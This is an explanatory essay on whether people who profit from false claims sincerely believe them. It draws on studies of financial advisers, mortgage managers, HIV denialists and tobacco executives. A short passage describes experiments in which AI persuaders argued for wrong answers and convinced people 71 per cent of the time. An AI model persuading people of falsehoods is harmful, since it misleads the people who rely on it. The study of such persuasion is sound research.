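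The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that he thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. A seller who promises too much will later face disappointed customers, whether or not she believed her promises. Von Hippel and Trivers could answer that these customers will question her closely, which is when a liar is most likely to give herself away. No experiment has followed sincere and lying sellers for long enough to find out which are more convincing over time.

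A few studies do vary whether people believe a public claim. The debating study was one, but it found too weak a link between belief and speakers' scores to settle anything. In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024), 164 people wrote arguments in German for statements such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, then reported whether they believed them. They felt more persuasive when they did. But that measures the writers' confidence, not readers' reactions, and the students in San Diego had overestimated how well they would come across when they were sincere.

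*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes a similar task, in which each person argues both that low-fat food is healthier than high-fat food and that it isn't. Having the same person argue both sides removes differences in talent. But people usually know more arguments for what they already think, so what they write for the other side may be weaker for that reason alone.

The most recent experiments use AI agents as speakers. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), researchers gave the agents beliefs of different strengths. With all but one of the language models tested, agents given a stronger belief in their own case were better at persuading other agents. This probably tells us little about people, because a belief supplied by a programmer may work more like an instruction to argue harder.

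*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, across people's first and last rounds, AI persuaders succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71 per cent when they argued for a wrong one. The researchers' preplanned analyses found only limited evidence of a difference. Persuaders arguing for a wrong answer were also much more likely to concede. Neither a determined liar nor a seller who had convinced herself would concede, so the advantage of arguing for the truth doesn't show which of them would be more convincing.

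### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would apply the coloured-balls method to a public claim. Researchers could choose a factual question few people have an opinion about, such as whether a reading programme improves children's test scores, and keep the result of a large trial secret until the end. They would recruit several hundred salespeople and pay them all the same commission to argue that the programme works.

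Each seller would read the same file of mixed evidence, so none would have better material than the others. Each would then privately see a signal about the secret result that was right three times out of four, and would not be allowed to mention it to anyone. Some sellers would end up convinced and others doubtful, for reasons unrelated to their talent. If the programme turned out not to work, the convinced sellers would be sincere but wrong, while the doubtful ones would be making a claim they thought was probably false.

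Every seller would then talk to the same listeners every two weeks for six months. Between conversations, the listeners could search for evidence and hear from critics, and after each conversation they would bet money on whether the programme worked. The researchers would also have to keep asking the sellers what they believed, in private and for money, because some sellers who doubted the programme might persuade themselves that it worked.

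To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point gap, such as 56 versus 52 per cent, the experiment would need about 2,400 listeners for the convinced sellers and another 2,400 for the doubtful ones. In practice it would need more, because listeners who hear the same talented seller will tend to respond alike. Researchers would have to tell every listener the truth afterwards, which is one reason to use claims about reading lessons rather than arthritis.

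If doubtful sellers did as well as convinced ones in the first month but lost their listeners as the questions got harder, von Hippel and Trivers would be right that short experiments with strangers underrate the value of belief. If the gap between the two groups was still about four points after six months of questions, a liar could make up for it with a slightly larger audience.

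## Whether people who profit from false claims believe them

Asking sellers whether they believe their own claims is not much use, because liars and believers will both say yes. The Dominion lawsuit provided better evidence by making Fox's private messages public, but such evidence is rare, so researchers usually have to infer belief from behaviour. The most useful behaviour is what people do with their own money or bodies when they think nobody is watching.

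### Why privacy matters

A seller who believes that her capsules relieve arthritis should take them when her own knees hurt. A seller who knows they are useless has no reason to, unless a customer can see her. Suppose that, among sellers with sore knees, 80 per cent of believers take the capsules at home and so do 10 per cent of liars, perhaps out of faint hope. If we start with even odds that a seller is a believer, learning that she takes them in private raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. Now suppose that 80 per cent of believers and 70 per cent of liars take them in front of customers. If we know only that she does this, the odds are 8 to 7, a probability of 53 per cent, so we have learned almost nothing.

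A seller's use of her own product is evidence that she believes her claims only if she would lose something by being wrong. If she has a warehouse full of capsules, she loses very little by taking two a day, but she would lose a lot by taking them instead of a medicine that works.

People can fail this test without being liars. A seller who believes in her knee capsules may not take them because her own knees are healthy, and a young financial adviser may sensibly hold riskier investments than he recommends to a retired client. The test is therefore most informative when sellers and their customers have similar needs.

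### Financial advisers and their own savings

Many financial advisers recommend actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments, over cheap index funds that follow the market. Most research finds that the active funds do worse after fees. Advisers often earn commissions on the funds they sell, so critics suspect them of recommending products they would not buy themselves.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, checked this by comparing Canadian advisers' own investments with their clients'. According to their 2018 working paper, two firms supplied records from 1999 to 2013 on 4,407 advisers and their 488,263 clients. Of the advisers, 3,276 kept personal accounts at their firm, and most of the rest were beginners. Clients could not see an adviser's account unless the adviser showed it to them.

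The advisers bought much the same investments as their clients. Clients held 1.5 per cent of their money in index funds, and advisers held 1.2 per cent. Clients' funds charged an average of 2.36 per cent a year, and advisers' funds charged 2.43 per cent. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45 per cent chance that at least one of his clients bought it in the same month. The chance was never above 4 per cent for clients of other advisers picked at random.

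With these choices, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less after fees than benchmarks with similar risk, even counting the commissions that advisers received on their own purchases. If the benchmark grew by 6 per cent a year, $100,000 would become about $321,000 in 20 years, compared with about $181,000 at 3 per cent.

An adviser might hold bad funds so that he can tell clients he owns them. Linnainmaa and colleagues looked for signs of this among more than 400 advisers who had stopped advising and so had no clients to impress. Nearly 90 per cent of them kept their accounts at the firm. They went on buying funds that had recently done well, and the funds they chose were as expensive as before, compared with others of the same type.

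Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds they bought only for themselves had higher fees and riskier records than the ones they bought only for clients. An adviser who bought the same funds as his clients just to keep up appearances would have invested the rest of his money better. Advisers who had the most of their own money invested, relative to their clients, also had portfolios most like their clients'.

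This is strong evidence that the typical adviser in the sample believed in what he sold. But the correlation between an adviser's habits and those his clients shared ranged from 0.14 to 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a minority may have recommended investments they would not buy themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues add that advisers at other firms or in other countries may behave differently. A firm could also profit from misleading clients by hiring only advisers who sincerely favor expensive investments, though the firms in this sample did little to screen their advisers, who ran their own businesses under the firms' brands.

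Professionals in other fields don't always follow their own advice. The working paper cites a study of American estate agents, who left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. Pharmacists and chefs tend to buy cheaper own-label products instead of national brands. An estate agent who tells a client to accept a quick offer but holds out for a better one on her own house seems to know that her advice was poor.

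### Trades that helped only the adviser

An earlier draft of the Canadian study, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), used a slightly different sample and found that the same advisers sometimes put their own interests ahead of their clients'. Many clients owned funds that charged a penalty for selling within seven years. On a $10,000 investment in such a fund, the fund company typically paid the adviser's firm $500 at the start and $50 a year afterwards, and the adviser kept most of it. Once the penalty expired, moving the client to another kind of fund could raise the yearly payment to $100.

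Sales of these funds jumped at exactly seven years. When clients moved into a new fund at that point, it was the same type as the old one 88 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent in other months. This doesn't support the idea that clients were waiting for the penalty to end so that they could change their investments. Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that the trades served only the advisers.

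Even so, they thought beliefs mattered more than commissions. Differences in advisers' pay explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in how eagerly clients bought the previous year's winners. Adding the advisers' own habits raised that to 11.2 per cent. This shows that the advisers' habits had more influence than their pay, but not that either had a large influence, because most of the variation remained unexplained.

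An adviser could therefore sincerely believe in active funds and still choose when to switch a client's funds for his own benefit. He might even have thought the switch harmless, since the client paid no penalty and ended up with much the same investment. We can't tell from his own portfolio whether he thought so.

### Mortgage managers who bought houses

Between 2000 and 2006, house prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled. By the end of 2011 they had fallen by more than 30 per cent. Banks had been turning home loans into securities and selling them to investors, who lost heavily when borrowers stopped paying. Many people thought the bankers must have seen the crash coming.

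*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mortgage managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, taken from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference in Las Vegas. It did the same for 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. If the managers knew that a crash was near, they should have sold homes in 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

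In 2005, the managers sold their homes less often than the analysts and lawyers did, and bought more often. For every 1,000 homeowners in each group, the managers sold a home without replacing it 24 times, compared with 44 for the analysts and 60 for the lawyers. The managers bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one 121 times, compared with 70 and 82. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, the gap in purchases between managers and analysts was statistically significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers was not. The managers' lead over the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

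Cheng and colleagues also calculated how each person would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By 2010, all three groups were worse off than if they had not traded. The managers had lost the most from trading, about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts.

The sample included people at firms that issued the securities and people at firms that invested in them. Those at the issuing firms did about 6 points worse with their own homes than the others. If they had known that they were selling something about to collapse, we would expect them to have done better.

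However, people buy second homes for holidays or status as well as for investment, and the managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts'. Cheng and colleagues reply that someone who expected a crash would also have expected the bonuses to stop, yet the managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their pay. The managers also sold the homes they had bought in the boom sooner than the other groups did, often after losing their jobs, so they did not enjoy them for long. Their second homes were more likely than the analysts' to be flats, possibly bought to rent out.

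The study covers only middle managers. Cheng and colleagues chose them because they priced and traded the securities, while a chief executive may learn of a problem late. But a vice president's home purchases don't show what his chief executive knew. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see people's other investments, so a manager who bought a beach house may also have bet against housing shares. They think such bets are unlikely to explain the results because making them was difficult and costly.

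The managers' homes are also weak evidence of what they thought of the loans they were selling. They did not borrow on the terms offered to people with poor credit, and they could have believed that house prices would keep rising while knowing that many borrowers could not afford their loans.

### False statements about the loans

In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), Piskorski, Seru and Witkin compared what sellers told investors about the loans with what was true. They found false information about the borrower's equity, the part of the home's value not covered by debt, in 7 to 14 per cent of loans. Those loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar ones.

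Piskorski and colleagues think that false information about loans probably entered late in the chain between lender and investor, after borrowers had finished the paperwork. That makes it less likely that banks were passing on, in good faith, the lies that borrowers tell on their applications. The researchers found false information in securities sold by every reputable firm they examined. In a 2013 version of the paper, they reported that the problem was largely unrelated to how firms paid their top managers, which makes it harder to blame a few badly designed bonus schemes.

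Griffin (2021), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, concludes more bluntly that the banks "knowingly" misreported important facts about the loans, that inflated property valuations were normal, and that lenders who committed fraud gained market share. According to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), he drew on more than 80 papers and 11 banks' settlements with the US Justice Department.

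These studies show more clearly that statements were false than who knew it. A bank may settle a case to avoid a trial, and a trader may sell a security without seeing the loan files that a colleague altered. Still, lawsuits turned up emails in which people who helped create the securities called them garbage. Cheng and colleagues mention those emails and note that they seldom came from the most senior executives.

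Both sets of findings can be true if the managers were sincerely optimistic about house prices but some were dishonest about loans. While prices rose, a borrower who could not pay could sell the house at a profit and clear the debt, so a false figure in a loan file may have seemed harmless. Cheng and colleagues suggest that optimism and bad incentives can reinforce each other in this way.

Similarly, a seller who believes her capsules relieve arthritis may invent letters from happy customers to persuade people to try them. She would pass the test of taking the capsules at home, but that tests only her belief that they relieve arthritis, so her honesty about the letters has to be checked separately.

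### Joe Mercola's recorded conversations

Joe Mercola, an American doctor who sells alternative remedies, puts his fortune at more than $300 million. Jonathan Jarry of the McGill Office for Science and Society watched more than 50 hours of recorded conversations between Mercola and his personal medium, Christopher Johnson, about business, science and relationships. Jarry expected Mercola to laugh at some point about the people buying his supplements, but Mercola never did.

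Mercola did criticise himself for having once promoted putting ozone gas into the rectum. By the time of the recordings he was using carbon dioxide instead, and Jarry thinks he did so at least once on camera while talking to Johnson. Like the seller who blamed the dose, Mercola rejected one version of the treatment but kept the underlying idea.

Mercola's use of carbon dioxide is better evidence that he believed his claims than the lack of a confession. If he was deceiving the public, he might also have deceived his medium, or had no reason to mention something they both understood. If half of all liars would keep quiet for 50 hours, his silence would only double the odds that he was sincere. It is harder to think of a dishonest reason for using the gas, which was uncomfortable, potentially dangerous and poor publicity. Johnson was watching, though, so Mercola did not do this entirely in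 private.

Jarry also changed his mind about Johnson. He first took him for a con artist because Johnson barely pretended to go into a trance. After Jarry published his findings, new sources came forward, and long conversations with them persuaded him that Johnson was also a believer. Jarry suspects that people who pretend often enough end up fooling themselves, as Hyman did with palmistry.

These judgements by one journalist about two men don't show what most supplement sellers think, and Jarry says it is almost impossible to know how many are lying. He still strongly suspects that profit is one of Mercola's motives, though a profit motive is compatible with sincere belief.

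### Saying it without believing it

People also repeat claims that they neither believe nor quite disbelieve. Levy (2023), in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, argues that far fewer people hold bizarre beliefs than surveys suggest. In one study, researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was bigger. Trump voters were more likely than Hillary Clinton's voters to choose Trump's crowd, although Obama's was obviously bigger, and better-educated Republicans were more likely to do so than less-educated ones. Levy thinks the educated ones had followed the argument about the crowds, recognised the pictures and used the question to show support for Trump.

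Others answer falsely for fun, or because they don't think a question such as whether Obama is the Antichrist deserves a serious answer. Paying people for accuracy narrows the gap between the parties' answers to factual questions, which suggests that some people knew their partisan answers were wrong. But as with the debaters' prize, money is an imperfect test of belief, because giving up a larger reward to stick with the party's answer signals more loyalty.

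Levy suggests that people can be wrong about what they believe. Conspiracy theories are entertaining, and an adult can become so absorbed in one that he forgets he is playing. A child who plays doctor with a toy giraffe soon notices that it isn't a patient, but nothing in daily life corrects a man who plays at exposing a stolen election. One popular theory held that the furniture retailer Wayfair was trafficking children, because its website listed expensive cabinets with girls' names. Someone who really believed this would surely do more than post about it.

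People are often unwilling to bet on the conspiracy theories they endorse, and researchers usually take this as a sign that the endorsement was insincere. Levy thinks that in some cases the offer of a bet leads people to examine the claim carefully for the first time and discover that they don't believe it. A commentator who won't bet his own money on a claim may therefore not have been lying when he made it, though he wasn't reporting a firm belief either.

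Commentators also profit from many claims that they can't easily act on in private. Mercola can use his own remedies and an adviser can buy his own funds, but a commentator who says that an election was stolen has few such options. His messages to friends may be the only evidence of whether he believes it, and outsiders usually won't see them.

Levy does not think all false beliefs are like this. Beliefs guide behavior, so he accepts that people who refuse a vaccine or vote against climate policy year after year are sincere about at least part of what they say. Such a voter may doubt that climate change is dangerous and call it a hoax without believing in a worldwide plot by scientists.

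### An argument among AI safety advocates

In a 2025 online exchange, people concerned with AI safety (preventing disasters caused by advanced AI) disagreed about how honest their allies were. One writer accepted that some advocates plan to use effective messages even if they are misleading, but thought that more advocates deceive themselves. In this writer's view, these advocates stop questioning a claim when they notice that it helps the cause, and gradually come to believe it.

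Another writer agreed that this happened often, but thought it was more common elsewhere. He thought people in AI safety stood out for being more capable of deceiving others on purpose. He said he would be more on guard with them than with political parties, universities or religions, but less than with the leading AI companies or the American military. He cited FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a case that combined deliberate deception and self-deception. Its founder had given money to AI safety before a jury convicted him of fraud.

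A third participant, with ten years in the community, said he had never seen anyone plan such deception, and he thought FTX was too extreme a case to show what was routine. His organisation tested its explanations on volunteers to see what confused them, but it also tried to report its real views and uncertainties. The second writer replied that many people took up the testing but dropped the effort to report their real views and uncertainties.

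Nobody in the exchange offered a count, and everyone generalised from people they knew. Advocates' private choices could help show whether they fear AI. Someone who expects a disaster within ten years might turn down a well-paid job to work on preventing it, or stop saving for old age. But those choices would not settle this dispute, because a person who is terrified of AI can still use a misleading argument to frighten others. The mortgage managers may similarly have combined honest optimism with false paperwork.

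### Motivated belief or ordinary error

If the seller who relied on a flawed trial and the seller who blamed the dose both take their own capsules every night, we can be fairly confident both are sincere. But we can't tell which of them talked herself into believing her claims without knowing what each would have believed if she had nothing to sell.

The Canadian records allow a rough version of this comparison, because some advisers had been clients of the same firms before they began to advise. The funds they bought ranked, on average, in the 67th percentile for the previous year's returns when they were clients and in the 64th after they became advisers. The fees they paid and their preference for active funds hardly changed either. Earning commissions does not seem to have changed their views, so their belief in active funds probably came first. People who think that skilled managers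 can beat the market are presumably more likely to become advisers. That looks more like ordinary error than motivated reasoning, although a few of them may already have worked for the firm in another job, and investors can have other reasons to overrate their own judgement.

Levy would expect ordinary error to be common. He thinks most false beliefs come from reasonable trust in unreliable sources, and that psychologists exaggerate the role of wishes. For example, better-educated Republicans are more likely than others in their party to reject climate science, and he thinks this is because they know better whom their side trusts. But motivated reasoning could also explain the finding, since education makes it easier to find fault with unwelcome research.

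The mortgage study is harder to interpret. The managers were more optimistic than the analysts, and those who issued securities did worse with their homes than those who invested in securities. This fits Trivers's idea that people who must persuade others first persuade themselves. But we would see the same pattern if optimists about housing chose to work in mortgages, or if working in a booming business made people hopeful. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't distinguish between reasons for missing the crash, and that even someone who weighed the available information fairly might have missed it.

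The experiments in *Bribing the Self* could isolate motivated belief because the researchers controlled when each adviser learned about the commission. Outside the lab, nobody randomly assigns people to jobs such as selling mortgages, so changes in the law are the closest substitute. Britain banned commissions on investment advice in 2013, and Australia had passed a similar reform the year before. If advisers there had then moved their own savings into index funds, it would suggest that commissions had been shaping their beliefs. The Canadian results suggest that most would have kept the same investments. Even a clear shift would be ambiguous, because the ban might also end the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases, making expensive funds a worse deal even for advisers who sincerely believed in them.

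## Whether sincere error or deliberate lying does more harm

Even if most people who profit from false claims believe them, as the Canadian advisers seem to have, a few liars could do more total harm than the believers if each liar reached more people or sold something more dangerous.

### The parts of harm

The harm a group of advocates does depends on how many of them there are, how many people each one reaches, what share of those people they convince, how long they continue, and how much each convinced person loses. These factors multiply, so several modest differences between groups can produce a large difference in harm.

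Suppose 100 liars and 300 believers sell arthritis capsules, and each seller convinces 200 new customers a year. The liars close after two years, when complaints start to cause trouble, while the believers carry on for ten. One in 100 of the liars' customers gives up a medicine that works. Two in 100 of the believers' customers do, because believers see no danger to warn them about. In total, 400 of the liars' 40,000 customers give up their medicine, compared with 12,000 of the believers' 600,000.

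The believers have done 30 times as much damage as the liars, although none of them is more persuasive than a liar. There are three times as many of them, they last five times as long, and they put each customer at twice the risk. The advantage that truthful speakers had in the San Diego videos would add only 8 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, liars can do more harm. If each liar in the example reached 30 times as many people, the two totals would be equal, and a single liar can take a great deal, as Madoff did. Believers also do not always last longer. A seller who relied on a flawed trial stops as soon as someone shows her the correction, while a liar may reopen under another name. The believers who last are mostly those who explain away whatever goes wrong. Nobody has measured all these quantities for any real market, so the best evidence comes from cases in which researchers have tried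 to count the victims.

### Two people who doubted that HIV causes AIDS

In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the virus now called HIV was not enough to cause AIDS. The evidence against him soon became overwhelming, but according to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* (Smith, 2024), his position at a famous university gave the idea credibility with journalists and the public.

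One of the people he convinced was Christine Maggiore, who owned a clothing company in Los Angeles and learned in 1992 that she had HIV. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Mother’s Denial, a Daughter’s Death*, she first accepted that the virus would kill her, spent months depressed, and then volunteered to warn schoolchildren about it. After talking to Duesberg in 1994, she began reading about the science and came to think that flu jabs, pregnancy or a common infection could produce a positive test. She wrote a book that sold 50,000 copies and founded an organisation with a hotline for pregnant women with HIV who wanted to avoid the drugs.

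Maggiore followed her own advice. She took no HIV medication during her pregnancies, breast-fed both children and tested neither. In March 2005 she told a radio host that their excellent health showed her choices were well founded. Seven weeks later her three-year-old daughter, Eliza Jane, died, and the coroner concluded that the cause was AIDS-related pneumonia. Maggiore said she was "not second-guessing or questioning" her understanding of the issue. She and her husband hired a toxicologist who blamed an allergic reaction to an antibiotic. He sat on an advisory group of the organisation she had founded, according to the magazine POZ. Maggiore died in 2008, aged 52, after refusing medication for her own infection.

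Maggiore's failure to protect her children is very strong evidence that she was sincere, since a liar who knew the truth would have protected them. She also had an obvious reason to want the claim to be true, because it meant she would not die of AIDS. Motivated reasoning is therefore likely, though nobody can show what she would have concluded if her test had been negative.

She estimated that she had won over about 50 women with HIV. Untreated mothers passed the virus to their babies in about a quarter of pregnancies, while full treatment cut the risk to below 2 per cent. If each of the 50 women had had one baby and refused treatment, about 12 of the babies would have caught HIV, instead of about one with full treatment. The true figure could be much lower, because some of the women may never have been pregnant.

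Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, held similar views and had far more power. In 1999 he said that the AIDS drug AZT was toxic and that his government would not provide it, and he then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS at all. The next year he invited Duesberg to a debate with AIDS scientists and talked to Maggiore at a conference in Durban, though she can't have started his doubts, because he already had them. His health minister recommended lemon juice, beetroot and garlic, and his government restricted nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to baby and that the manufacturer was offering free. The government also held up $72 million that the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment, had awarded to one province.

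### Counting the lives lost in South Africa

*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimates the harm this policy did by comparing the number of people who got the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could feasibly have treated. It assumes that a willing government could have reached 5 per cent of the people who needed treatment in 2000 and 50 per cent in 2005, as prices fell and foreign money arrived. This is cautious, because neighbouring Botswana reached 85 per cent and Namibia 71.

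For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between feasible and actual treatment. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died, and the country treated 23 per cent of those in need when it could have treated 50. That gap of 27 points gives 86,400 avoidable deaths. The total for the six years is 334,300, or about a fifth of all AIDS deaths in the period. Treatment would have given these people an average of 6.7 more years of life.

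Chigwedere and colleagues used the same method for babies, about 60,000 of whom caught HIV from their mothers in 2005. They thought nevirapine could have reached another 25 per cent of mothers that year, and it cut transmission by 47 per cent, which gives 7,050 avoidable infections. Their total for the six years was 35,532.

The result depends mainly on how many people the government could have treated. If it could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, the number of lives lost falls to 226,800, and if it could have matched Namibia, the number rises to 503,300. In a separate estimate, Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, avoided guessing what was feasible by using the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy, as her benchmark. She calculated that the whole country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths and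 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007 by providing drugs at the same rate. Her period is longer, so the death totals are not directly comparable, but both are in the hundreds of thousands.

Some later accounts blame Mbeki for more than this. In the SAMRC's *Statement on Comments by former President Thabo Mbeki on HIV and AIDS* (2022), South African scientific bodies wrote that his administration's ambiguity had caused life expectancy to fall from 62 years in 1994 to 52.5 in 2005. Much of that fall would have happened anyway. The epidemic was already widespread when he took office in 1999, and Chigwedere and colleagues attribute only 5,400 of the 270,000 deaths in 2000 to his government.

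Mbeki seems to have meant what he said. A government that only wanted to save money would have accepted a free drug and a foreign grant. In 2022, 14 years after leaving office, he raised his old doubts again, and scientists criticised him for it. According to GroundUp's *TAC slams Mbeki over his views on HIV*, he said he would still ask the same questions. But he may partly have been defending his reputation, and he is at most a marginal example of a grifter, since it is not clear what he gained from the claim.

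### What the tobacco companies knew

The tobacco industry is a much clearer case of knowing dishonesty. By the early 1950s, studies of patients, experiments on animals and chemical analysis of smoke pointed to cigarettes as a cause of lung cancer. Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* uses internal documents to show how much of this the companies accepted in private. Lorillard's director of research wrote in 1946 that there was just enough evidence to justify presuming that tobacco contributes to cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company's managers and reported that the clinical data confirmed the link. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the paper was causing cancer, and learned that it was the tobacco.

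On 14 December 1953 the heads of six leading tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Three weeks later, American manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. They repeated this position for more than 40 years. According to Nautilus, the chief executives first acknowledged the dangers under oath in 1998.

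Proctor concludes that industry insiders clearly knew by the mid-1950s that cigarettes were dangerous. The documents prove this best for the scientists who wrote them. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the charges would turn out to be false, and some chief executives may have believed this at first. Their sincerity becomes much harder to believe as the evidence accumulates. In 1961 the research director of Philip Morris reported that the company had found carcinogens in nearly every class of compound in cigarette smoke. Ten years later its chairman told television viewers that he did not believe cigarettes were hazardous.

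The campaign also relied on honest doubters. Its planners wanted to fund research and "amplify the skeptics", in the words of *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Such doubt was common in 1960, when only a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer and 43 per cent of doctors smoked regularly. A scientist who sincerely doubted the link could take the industry's money without lying.

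The tobacco industry measured some of the results itself. In 1972 it made a film called *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know*, which it showed to hundreds of thousands of people, including high school students. The share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9 per cent before the screening to 57.1 per cent straight after it, though some may have changed their minds back later.

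Nobody has a comparable figure for how many people the campaign killed. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Tobacco industry* (2019), the industry's success in defeating tobacco control led to an epidemic that kills 8 million people a year. But that is the toll of smoking, and many people would have smoked even if the companies had told the truth in 1954. Proctor takes the recovery in cigarette sales after 1953 as a sign that the campaign worked, though addiction might have brought smokers back without it.

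A rough calculation shows how much smoking the campaign would have had to cause to match the deaths in South Africa. Proctor estimates that cigarettes cause about one death for every million smoked, roughly 25 years later. Americans smoked about 630 billion in 1982, the peak year, which implies 630,000 deaths. If the campaign accounted for a tenth of that smoking, it caused 63,000 of those deaths, and a little over five such years would equal the 334,300 deaths in South Africa. At 1 per cent, it would take 53 such years. The campaign lasted about 45 years and reached beyond the United States, so it probably did more harm unless its effect on sales was very small.

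### What two cases can show

We can't tell from these cases whether liars or believers do more harm on average. People remember them because so many died, and a list of disasters leaves out both the liars who fooled few people and the believers whose mistakes hurt nobody. The cases also differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. One campaign protected sales of an addictive product, and the other kept a treatment from people who wanted it. The tobacco campaign lasted decades, while the worst of the South African policy lasted about six years.

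They do show that sincerity gives no protection. In 2000, more than 5,000 scientists signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, and the policy continued, though some people would expect a president who honestly doubts a drug to change his mind when so many scientists tell him he is wrong.

The cases of Maggiore and Mbeki also suggest that an advocate's power can matter more than his state of mind. Both distrusted AIDS drugs, and both seem to have been sincere. Maggiore influenced perhaps 50 women directly, while Mbeki controlled the health policy of a country with about five million infected people. The most dangerous sincere advocate may therefore be someone in power, even if he is an unremarkable speaker.

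### When there is no lie to expose

The usual remedy for a lie is to expose it and punish the liar. Lawsuits in the 1990s made the tobacco companies' documents public, and in 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades. This was a success, but cigarette consumption in the United States had already been falling since 1982. Many smokers must have quit because they learned that cigarettes were dangerous, without needing proof that anyone had lied.

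Maggiore's critics had no secret documents to find. Child welfare officials investigated her in 2000 because her son had not had an HIV test. The caseworker reported that the parents were "extremely focused on child's well-being", and the agency found no neglect. Thomas Lyon, a law professor, said that such agencies expect a filthy house and a mother who doesn't care. After her daughter's death, prosecutors decided not to charge Maggiore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Christine Maggiore, vocal skeptic of AIDS research, dies at 52*, they thought criminal negligence would be hard to prove because she had sought medical advice. A case against any thorough believer is similarly hard to prove when the legal test depends on what the person knew or suspected.

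Publicity about the consequences did more to slow the AIDS denial movement. Smith thinks the movement lost momentum after the deaths of Maggiore and her daughter, although Maggiore's closest allies did not change their minds. The movement has recovered since the Covid pandemic, partly by joining with opponents of vaccines, so the effect lasted perhaps 15 years.

The most effective remedy in South Africa did not require proof that Mbeki was lying. In 2002 a campaign group won a Constitutional Court case that forced the state to give the drugs to pregnant women with HIV, as Health24's *Mbeki is a coward and his Aids denialism was catastrophic* (2016) recounts. But enforcing such a ruling takes time, and three years later fewer than 30 per cent of the women who needed the treatment were getting it.

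### Seeing the evidence before the commission

Another approach is to prevent a sincere bias from forming. In *Bribing the Self*, a commission influenced advice less when advisers learned about it late. Kish (2020) notes in *Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* that the commission also had less influence when one investment was obviously better. An employer can make the better choice more obvious by replacing vague instructions such as "recommend what suits the client" with a checklist of fees, risks and past returns.

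In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) studied whether advisers would choose to protect themselves from bias, using online experiments with more than 8,900 people. In the basic version, an adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 per cent chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80 per cent chance, or a bad version, with a 40 per cent chance. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B and earned 15 cents for recommending the product that carried a commission.

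Suppose the commission is on B, and the draw pays nothing. The bad version is three times as likely as the good one to produce such a draw, so there is now a 75 per cent chance that B is bad. On average B will pay the client $1.00 and A will pay $1.20. The adviser can earn 15 cents by recommending B, which would leave her client with 20 cents less on average than A would.

Of the advisers who faced a conflict like this, 79 per cent recommended the product with the commission if they learned about the commission before seeing the draw, compared with 62 per cent if they saw the draw first. The order made no real difference when the commission and the evidence favoured the same product. Clients had little defence, since 84 per cent of them followed the advice.

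The researchers then let other advisers choose whether to see the evidence or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45 per cent of the general sample and 55 per cent of a sample of finance and legal professionals asked to see the evidence first. Many of them said they wanted to avoid bias. When seeing the evidence first cost 5 cents, a third of the commission, 30 per cent chose it. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, 41 per cent paid to do so.

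Advisers chose whether to see the commission or the evidence first, and a computer gave them their chosen order three times out of four. This separated the effect of the order from the kind of person who chose it. Among advisers who got the order they chose, those who chose to see the commission first recommended the product that paid it 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who chose to see the evidence first. There was no gap among advisers who did not get the order they chose.

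This supports letting advisers commit in advance, but advisers who made more selfish choices in a separate task were less likely to volunteer to see the evidence first. A compulsory rule would cover them too. Among advisers who wanted to see the commission first, those who had to see the evidence first gave less self-serving advice than those who saw the commission first.

The result also bears on the old puzzle of how people can deceive themselves on purpose. Advisers who asked to see the commission first gained from doing so, which they should not have if choosing to be biased removed the bias. But not all of them were planning to deceive themselves. About 36 per cent simply said they were interested in the commission, and some may have knowingly given bad advice.

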